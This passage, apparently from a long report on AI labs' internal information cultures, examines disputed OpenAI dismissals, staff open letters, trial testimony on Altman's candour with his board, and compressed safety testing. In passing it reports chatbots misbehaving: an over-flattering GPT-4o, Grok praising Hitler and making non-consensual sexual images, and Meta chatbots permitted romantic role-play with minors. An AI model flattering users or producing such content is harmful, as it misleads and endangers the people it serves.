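| Internal channels | By his account, colleagues, leaders and board | She raised her objections inside the company | By their account, Balesni kept managers and executives informed |
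| Treatment of others | He says sharing drafts with outsiders was normal; no figures | Unknown | Many other staff criticised the pace of AI; use of Signal by others unknown |
| Problem fixed | Disputed | Unknown | OpenAI agreed with their recommendations |

The treatment of their colleagues is evidence against the simplest explanation of the October case, that OpenAI punished the three for their opinions. All three had posted on X in September, calling for labs to slow down or highlighting safety concerns. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad he was allowed to say so. But 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for tools to slow AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them for it. If OpenAI dismissed people for this opinion alone, there would probably have been many more than three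 dismissals.

This test does not rule out a narrower version. The three dealt closely with outsiders who could judge OpenAI's safety work, which most signatories had no occasion to do. OpenAI may have objected to how they did it or to how much the outsiders learned. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, in mid-November it named METR as one of four organisations that would place assessors inside the company. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three to keep METR out, although by then breaking a public promise would have had serious consequences for the company.

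Much then depends on whether the rule existed when they broke it. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say they were still being written during the investigation. OpenAI could largely resolve this by publishing the policy with its date, without exposing anyone's private affairs. If Korbak and colleagues are right, the dismissals fail Reason's test of a just culture even if every allegation about the staff's conduct is true, because staff could not have known what was prohibited. Whistleblower law mostly protects reports to government agencies or within the company, not messages to a private evaluator.

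Evidence is missing on how OpenAI treated other people who, like Aschenbrenner, sent drafts to outside researchers. If dozens did so and kept their jobs, his claim about the memo becomes much more credible. Beiermeister's dismissal could usefully be compared with the treatment of other executives accused of discrimination, but such cases rarely become public.

### Disputed dismissals at other labs

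Other companies have had such disputes too, but the closest parallels to OpenAI's are older or concern other parts of the business. Google parted with Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, in December 2020, after managters told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google's names off it. Google said she resigned, and she said it fired her. Two months later it dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both women worked in Google's research division before part of it merged with DeepMind, so their cases are weak evidence about Google DeepMind today.

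Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, said in February 2025 that he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post ranked AI models by coding ability and placed the forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. Elon Musk had already talked publicly about Grok 3, so its existence was not secret. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in 2025, claiming that it had dismissed him for reporting security failures. Meta said he had performed poorly. Baig did not work in Meta's AI division.

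No comparable dismissal at Anthropic is widely known. That is mildly favourable to the company, but the press might never report a quiet dismissal, and until mid-2024 Anthropic's standard severance agreements forbade criticism of the company.

### The chilling effect on those who stay

Colleagues of the three could not see OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. They saw people who had criticised the company and worked with outsiders leave under escort, and had to guess what that meant for them. Suppose an employee thinks there is only a 30% chance that OpenAI dismissed the three for their contact with METR, and that if it did, sending a similar message would carry a 20% risk of dismissal. The overall risk is then 6%. Many people would rather not send an email that has a 6% chance of getting them fired, so the evaluators hear less even though the employee thinks OpenAI is probably telling the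 truth.

Vague explanations make this worse, because staff who do not know which act was forbidden will avoid everything that resembles it. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's assurance that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns does little to help, since a company that did so would say the same. A written rule with examples would let staff check whether their own conduct was allowed. Critics can also add to the fear. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next", which is frightening for a former colleague to read, whether or not it is true.

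The size of the effect is unclear. The three said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but they named nobody, and people who are afraid are unlikely to confirm it to a reporter. David Robinson published his essay two days after the news broke, but he was already leaving. If OpenAI staff post and publish less in the months after October 2026, outsiders should not take that as a sign that staff are less worried.

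Complaints of this kind are not new at OpenAI. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on research about the risks of AGI, and he told Fortune that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. The three researchers, by contrast, wrote that until the week of their dismissal they could raise concerns, disagree openly and draw on outside experts, with the company's encouragement. They had a reason to emphasize this openness, because they were asking OpenAI to live up to its past. But they had little reason to flatter a company that had just fired them, and their description is some of the better evidence that safety researchers at OpenAI could speak freely among themselves for much of 2025 and 2026.

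## Open letters and public dissent by current staff

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had signed an open letter that July, as had hundreds of colleagues who kept their jobs. Outsiders could take such a letter as a sign of a poor information culture, since staff may go public because managers ignored them or because nobody dared to raise the problem alone. But it could also be a sign of a good one, in which staff feel safe disagreeing openly.

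A few signs help to tell these apart. Staff who are afraid prefer to sign anonymously. The subject of the letter also matters, because a complaint about being silenced directly describes the information culture, while staff who call for a new law may have no dispute with their managers. Signing takes little courage if the chief executive has signed too. How the lab treats the signatories afterwards shows whether those who felt safe were right.

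All of these signs can mislead. Frightened employees may not trust a promise of anonymity enough to sign, so the lab whose staff are most afraid could have few signatures, none of them anonymous.

| Letter | Signatories | Anonymous | What they wanted | Lab leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff to their board, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Few, if any | Altman back, the board gone | Top executives signed |
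| Google DeepMind staff to their leaders, May 2024 | About 200, or 5% of staff | Names not public | No military customers | Did not agree |
| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | 13, of whom five still worked at a lab | 6 | Freedom to speak about risks | None signed |
| Google and OpenAI staff on military AI, early 2026 | Hundreds | Some | Refusal of the Pentagon's terms | Reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon |
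| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 at launch, over 1,300 later | 267 at launch | Government help to build ways of slowing AI | Several signed |

### The letter for Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The staff complained that the board had never given them written evidence for its accusations. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors left.

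This dissent may have been less fearless than it looked. People put their names to a demand that the highest authority in the company should go, but they were siding with the executives who would manage them if they won. They also had money at stake. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that OpenAI's commercial prospects made their equity worth millions of dollars.

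Not signing the letter was the risky choice for an employee who privately agreed with the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who did not sign, later said there had been pressure to do so. About 95% of staff signed, and staff rarely agree so completely on a contested question. If 70% truly wanted Altman back, and five in six of the others signed out of caution, the total would still be 95%. The letter is therefore very weak evidence that people at OpenAI could safely bring Altman bad news.

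### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets
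- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The Hill also lists Anthropic, where one of the DeepMind signatories used to work. The four who still worked at OpenAI, about 0.4% of its staff, all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name.

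Of the five letters, this one best fits the idea that internal channels had failed. Its signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements barred them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies that might be failing to act on those concerns, and that some of them feared retaliation. But Nanda, who signed it, explained that he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employer, and no criticism of how either treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought every lab trying to build AGI should give its staff whistleblower protections. So a signature does not show that the person had tried to report a problem internally without success.

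Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected to the fourth principle. He wrote that lab staff had always been free to voice worries about AGI, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. He thought the principle would destroy that trust by letting safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He and the anonymous signatories could both have been describing OpenAI accurately if staff were free to talk about catastrophe in general but not about particular test results.

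OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Platformer adds that OpenAI created a hotline for anonymous concerns. The hotline partly met the second principle, but the signatories had also wanted a way to raise concerns with regulators and with an independent organisation. Google declined to comment.

Signing did not shut people out of the industry. Two years later Nanda was still at Google, and two of the former OpenAI signatories, Daniel Ziegler and William Saunders, were working at Anthropic. The later careers of the four who were still at OpenAI when they signed would be more useful to know, but they signed anonymously, so outsiders cannot find out.

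### Letters about military work

TIME reported in August 2024 that about 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed an internal letter in May. They asked their leaders to find out whether militaries were using DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud business, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent future military use. Signing took some courage, since Google had dismissed about 50 workers a month earlier over office protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

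Signatories told TIME they had received no meaningful response after three months. Google said it was following its published AI principles. In February 2025, it removed the principles' promise not to build AI for weapons.

The Google employees who signed the letter had first raised their objection inside the company, and the letter reached the press only after they had waited. In Westrum's terms, their treatment looks like neglect. The leaders may instead have considered the objection and overruled it, but then one would expect them to have given the signatories a proper explanation. No report has emerged of Google punishing anyone for signing.

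The next dispute began early in 2026, when the US Department of War pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, staff at Google and OpenAI then called for limits too, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. The signatories accused the government of playing the labs off against one another, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They used the letter to tell colleagues and competitors, as well as their own managers, what they thought.

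OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within days and said the agreement contained limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is unclear how much the letter changed the terms. Hundreds of people had publicly opposed business that their leaders wanted, apparently without suffering for it, which favours the more hopeful reading, at least for disputes about policy.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

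"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

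The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number at launch, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. A copy of the list from the first day, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, makes it possible to compare the four labs with the most signatures:

| Lab | Signatures | Anonymous | Share anonymous |
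|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |

The labs do not appear to have published headcounts for that month, so precise shares of staff can't be calculated. Still, Anthropic's share was almost certainly higher than OpenAI's, because OpenAI would have had the higher share only if it had fewer than 62% as many employees, and it is almost certainly the larger company. Google's 191 signatories were about 0.1% of its more than 180,000 employees. Even if all of them worked at Google DeepMind, which had about 4,000 staff in 2024 by TIME's figures, they would have been under 5% of its staff. The differences may have more to do with how many people at each company work on frontier AI, and who passed the letter round, than with fear.

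The gap in anonymity between Google's and OpenAI's signatories is too wide to be chance. Google's staff may be more afraid of their employer, but a very large corporation may also have stricter rules about speaking in public, and Google's staff had less cover from senior leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several co-founders, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Google's best-known signatories, such as Anca Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety, were further from the top of the company.

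All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, while more than four in five of those who signed the 2026 letter gave their names. This change may not show progress at OpenAI, because the two letters asked for very different things and the company supported the second. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the second letter's wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the company's statement of support.

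### Why a welcome letter is a poor test

Two hypothetical labs each have 1,000 employees, 300 of whom agree with a letter. At one, staff feel free to disagree with their leaders, and 150 sign whether or not the leaders approve. At the other, staff fear their leaders, so 160 sign if the leaders approve, including a few who just want to please them, and five sign if the leaders disapprove. The totals are similar when the leaders approve, so an outsider can learn about fear from them only when the leaders disapprove.

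"Pacing the Frontier" was the kind of letter that leaders like, because nobody had to tell a manager anything unwelcome to sign it. The experts Nolan consulted thought that no lab could slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals, so a rule binding everyone might suit a lab well. A company could therefore have supported the letter sincerely even if its managers punished engineers for reporting a skipped test.

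The letter has some value as evidence. A lab that wanted to reassure customers and investors might have discouraged its staff from talking about losing control of AI, and these four labs evidently did not stop their staff from doing so. The comments that 70 signatories added are more informative, because some went well beyond what their leaders had endorsed. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen the pace of AI pressure labs to cut corners on safety. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager on Anthropic's operations staff, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal".

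No report has emerged of a lab punishing anyone for such a comment. Jasmine Wang made such a comment and OpenAI later dismissed her, but the reasons she and the company gave concerned other conduct.

### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

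Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a thread in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks thinks that developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

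The blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic gave CBS a routine statement about the strength of its safeguards. Then, on 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said the industry had lied about the risks for too long and that "we need to slow down". There has been no report of Anthropic disciplining Hubinger or Marks.

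This looks like a lab where people can speak, but the two researchers were repeating something their leaders already believed. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger had already made much of his case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), a post that began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He thanked Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, among those who had discussed or commented on it. That is decent evidence that worries about future systems reach the top of the company, but it also means that Hubinger said nothing new to his superiors in his reply to Coxon.

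The episode is more informative than the July letter because of its timing. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A company in that position would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to announce that it was not clearly on track to solve its central safety problem. A lab that habitually silenced messengers would have had a strong motive to do so then.

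A pathological lab would also have had a strong reason not to punish the two men, since Coxon's post had 169 million views by 13 September and journalists were watching Anthropic closely. If a pathological lab had only a 40% chance of visibly punishing them under those conditions, and a generative lab had no chance of doing so, then the absence of visible punishment favours "generative" by 1 to 0.6, or about 1.7 to 1.

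The number of insiders who agreed with Coxon is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hubinger, Marks and Benton did not speak independently of one another. Lichtenberg describes how opinions can cascade, as each person who speaks makes the next more willing to, until there appears to be more agreement than there is. The opposite is also possible, and paddo thinks people had believed this privately all along and said so once others had.

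Paddo argues that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Coxon had suggested a possible temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had written the day before the CNN interview that pacing did not mean halting training. Paddo's complaint is fair as a criticism of strategy, but it is not evidence that Amodei failed to take in the warning. The larger gap in the evidence is that neither Hubinger nor Marks accused Anthropic of a particular wrong decision, such as releasing a model that had failed a test, so their treatment reveals little about what would happen to a colleague who did.

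## Court testimony, leaked documents and press reports of internal dissent

Accusations about particular decisions are easier to find in court records, leaked documents and newspaper reports than in open letters. Some of this material dates from the time of the events, before anyone had to explain why they resigned. The most material has come from OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days. The crisis suits Westrum's typology because the dispute was about information. Much of the evidence became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused it of betraying its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

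### What Altman told the directors

In 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board responsible for holding the company to its mission. Tasha McCauley, a director, testified that this structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The directors' one public reason for dismissing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

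Helen Toner, another director, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright, according to Fortune (2024). For example, she said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company. She also said he gave them inaccurate information several times about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

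Altman appears to accept Toner's point about ChatGPT, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim check. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people expected it to become famous, so he may have thought it too minor to mention. Giving the directors wrong information about safety processes is much harder to excuse, because they needed accurate information to do their job.

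Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told the directors a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. The directors also discovered that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, the episode Daniel Kokotajlo later described. They learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it. If Hagey is right, an ordinary employee was willing to pass on bad news that the people responsible for telling the board had not reported.

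### Sutskever's memo

In October 2025, lawyers for both sides questioned Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who had asked him for it. The memo began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

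Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

Sutskever's secrecy is weaker evidence that concerns could not safely reach the board than it first appears. He wanted Altman dismissed, and anyone who wants to depose a chief executive will work in secret and wait for the votes, whether or not the complaint is justified. Still, it is a bad sign if a co-founder with a seat on the board could not safely tell the other directors for a year that the chief executive was lying, since a junior engineer would have found it even harder.

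The memo was less well documented than it looked. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went through it with Sutskever claim by claim. He had written, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. When asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told Eddy he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

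Without the cross-examination, an outsider would have seen 52 pages of apparent proof. Journalists who obtain such a document can establish that it is genuine and what its writer believed, but often not who told the writer. This matters for the New Yorker's investigation of Altman in April 2026, which drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the magazine's reporters described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei had left OpenAI by 2021, so his notes are at least partly independent of what Murati told Sutskever two years later. But he had been in a power struggle there and, by Sutskever's account, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

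One section of Sutskever's memo, titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", discussed meetings between Altman and Murati that Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, attended. According to Hagey, Murati had criticised Altman's management to his face, and he then brought Yoon to their regular meetings for weeks, until Murati told him she did not plan to share her criticism with the board. If this was retaliation, it would be mild suppression of a messenger in Westrum's sense. But a manager might also bring in the personnel department to calm a difficult working relationship. Yoon could say which explanation is right, but Sutskever never asked her.

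### Murati and the safety review

The court heard Murati's video deposition in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. She also said that by autumn 2023 he was "not always" candid with her, that he had undermined her, and that he had pitted executives against one another.

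The corresponding episode in Sutskever's memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo and the opinion of Jason Kwon, whom the memo described as general counsel. It involves two allegations. The first is that Altman misreported Kwon's advice to Murati. Murati is a first-hand witness to what Altman told her, and Kwon could testify to what he had advised. The second, more serious allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the safety board's review. Sutskever could not support this allegation, because he did not know whether the model had gone through the board. He also realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman was for or against the review.

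Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance and former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume both allegations were true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000. Someone who read only that an expert had condemned Altman for skipping a safety review might think the court had heard proof that he had.

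### The trial's evidence and its outcome

McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". They were also hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Toner described a pattern of behaviour, with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Under questioning, Altman rejected this description of himself (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

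These witnesses were not fully independent. Toner said the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided in her, and much of Sutskever's information came from Murati. But Toner had her own experience of what Altman told the board, and Murati repeated some of her criticisms under oath. Several allegations therefore have at least one direct witness:

| Allegation | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
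| Directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter | Toner, at first hand | May have been a misjudgement |
| Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review | Murati, at first hand | Altman denies being dishonest |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review | Musk's lawyers | Sutskever did not know whether it had |
| Altman set executives against one another | Murati and Sutskever, partly at first hand | Both now run other AI companies |
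| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Sutskever's memo | Sutskever never asked Yoon |
| Other people copied Altman's dishonesty | McCauley, from what others told her | Second-hand, no named example |

Sutskever's financial interests could have biased his testimony for or against Altman. His new company may compete with OpenAI, but he still owns a stake in OpenAI that has grown in value, and he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his lawyers. He also said that he signed the staff letter for Altman's return, days after voting to dismiss him, to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not changed his mind about Altman's honesty, so at least one person signed the letter without endorsing Altman.

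Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had shifted from research towards products and had closed her team in 2024. She said it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without work like her team's. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial products need huge amounts of computing power, but said that the mission did not necessarily need them. Her testimony is about priorities and does not establish whether managers listened to what her team found.

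Cross-examination is the main strength of court evidence, but the lawyers choose what to ask. Sutskever's lawyer did not hand over a second memo he had written, about Brockman, because, she said, Musk's side had never asked for it. Musk's lawyers also gave Sutskever exhibits with passages already highlighted. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that, in the trial's first week, nobody had yet mentioned that Musk's own chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and made sexual images of people without their consent. An outsider should therefore infer very little from the fact that a problem did not come up at the trial.

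Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist" and one of its witnesses, testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety, according to Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*. In Westrum's account, leaders shape an organization's information culture, so this is some evidence about xAI, which Musk later founded. But it is one outburst, years before xAI existed, and Achiam works for a competitor.

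Twelve former OpenAI employees sought to take part in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 with a brief accusing the company of abandoning its non-profit mission, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026), a repost of a Chinese news report from that month. In an accompanying declaration, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew of the nondisparagement agreements. The brief adds few new witnesses, since the group included Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Steven Adler and Campbell, who had already spoken out, and no one cross-examined the twelve on it.

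Fortune (2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI after two hours because he had sued too late, and did not rule on their merits. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case, according to DW. Musk plans to appeal. The verdict is not evidence about whether Altman was candid with his board, because the finding on timing did not depend on that. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no document had settled the matter after two weeks of testimony.

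Newer lawsuits have so far produced allegations but no testimony. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, wrote that the company "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If staff raised those flags and managers ignored them, that would be neglect of messengers, but the state still has to prove it. Four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, that month. The opening of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites newspaper articles for its main examples, so counting both the complaint and those articles would count the same evidence twice. Both cases could eventually force the companies to disclose internal messages, which would be much more useful evidence.

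### The WilmerHale review

Two of OpenAI's new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs, in which WilmerHale concluded that:

- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors had led to his dismissal
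- the directors' public statement accurately gave their reasons
- concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not caused the decision
- the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond
- they had the right to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal"

OpenAI did not release the full report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The published findings do not explain why the directors lost trust in Altman (9to5Mac, 2024). OpenAI also did not publish any finding on whether he had misled them, which is what an outsider would most like to know. If his conduct did not mandate removal, that could be because he had told the truth or because he had told lies that a board could forgive.

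The finding about product safety is compatible with Toner's account. Directors could think GPT-4 was safe to release and still object that the chief executive had told them something false about its approval. Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). His statement counts against the theory of a cynical coup.

OpenAI also created its anonymous hotline for staff after the review, a change that outsiders can check. But it shared too little of what WilmerHale found for the review to count as inquiry in Westrum's sense. There were legitimate reasons to share little, since witnesses may have spoken in confidence and Musk had first sued the company a week before the summary appeared.

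The old directors also handled the news poorly. The memo by Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested people they might talk to, but he did not recall them discussing whether to do so. They did not ask Altman for his side. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also badly misjudged his colleagues, expecting them not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Nearly all of them threatened to leave.

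### From the boardroom to the testing teams

Almost everything in this episode happened among about ten people. It is fairly strong evidence that information flowed badly between OpenAI's chief executive, some of his senior staff and his board in 2023, but much weaker evidence about whether an engineer could tell a manager that a model had failed a test. McCauley's remark about people copying Altman would connect the two levels, but she was repeating what she had heard.

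Evidence from lower-ranking staff comes mostly from unnamed sources in newspapers. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. One insider said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. A representative of the team responsible said a week was enough to finish the tests, but confirmed that the timing had been squeezed and conceded that this was not the best way to do it.

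The Financial Times then reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a particular dangerous capability. Their chance of finding it within 26 weeks is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94%, but their chance within one week is only 10%. Automated tests would need a 94% chance of finding it in the first week to make up for the lost time.

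Jan Leike's complaint about computing power was mostly about resources, but short tests also bear on information culture, because people in a generative organisation actively seek information. A lab that tests for a week finds fewer problems than one that tests for six months, so its managers would know less even if every result reached the right manager within the hour.

A reader cannot tell whether the eight sources were independent of one another, or whether some had also spoken to the Post. Their claims about dates and durations deserve more trust than their opinions of OpenAI's motives, because the company could easily have refuted false claims of that kind. Similarly, the six or so people who told Fortune that OpenAI had refused Leike's team computing power are more convincing because OpenAI never published figures to contradict them.

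Reports about other labs are thinner, partly because none of them has faced a trial like Musk's:

- **Google.** Bloomberg reported in April 2023, citing 18 current and former employees and internal messages, that staff had begged the company not to launch its chatbot Bard. A manager had overruled her own team's assessment that it was not ready. She said that she had passed the matter to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. This was before Google formed Google DeepMind.
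- **Google DeepMind.** Researchers told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the lab had made it harder to publish papers, including work that might make its Gemini models look bad. Such limits affect what outsiders learn more than what colleagues tell each other.
- **Anthropic.** WIRED published a leaked message in July 2025 in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek money from Gulf states, and that he was "not thrilled" about enriching dictators. He gave his staff unwelcome news and his reasons for it, but the message is no guide to how he takes such news from them.
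- **xAI.** A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was "a dead org" at the company. An engineer has since sued, saying xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

A leaked Meta document supports earlier reports from insiders. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that staff in several departments had warned that the company's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors. In August, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said the passages were a mistake, but its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, months after staff had reportedly raised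 the problem.

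## How labs respond in public when something goes wrong

Meta did not explain how its staff had come to approve the passages it removed from its chatbot rules. Westrum would call the removal a local fix, because Meta corrected the document Reuters had asked about but did not say whether it had corrected anything else.

A lab has to respond somehow when a failure becomes public, and anyone can read the response. In Westrum's table, failure leads to scapegoating, justice or inquiry, depending on the type of organisation. Using his six responses, one might code eight failures from 2025 and 2026 like this:

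| Failure | How it came to light | Coding | Change beyond the single case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: over-flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users complained | Local fix, then inquiry | Bad behaviour can block any launch |
| xAI: Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Users posted its answers | Local fix, then partial global fix | Published instructions, stricter review, monitoring |
| xAI: Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Users posted its answers | Local fix | Rewrote the code behind the bot |
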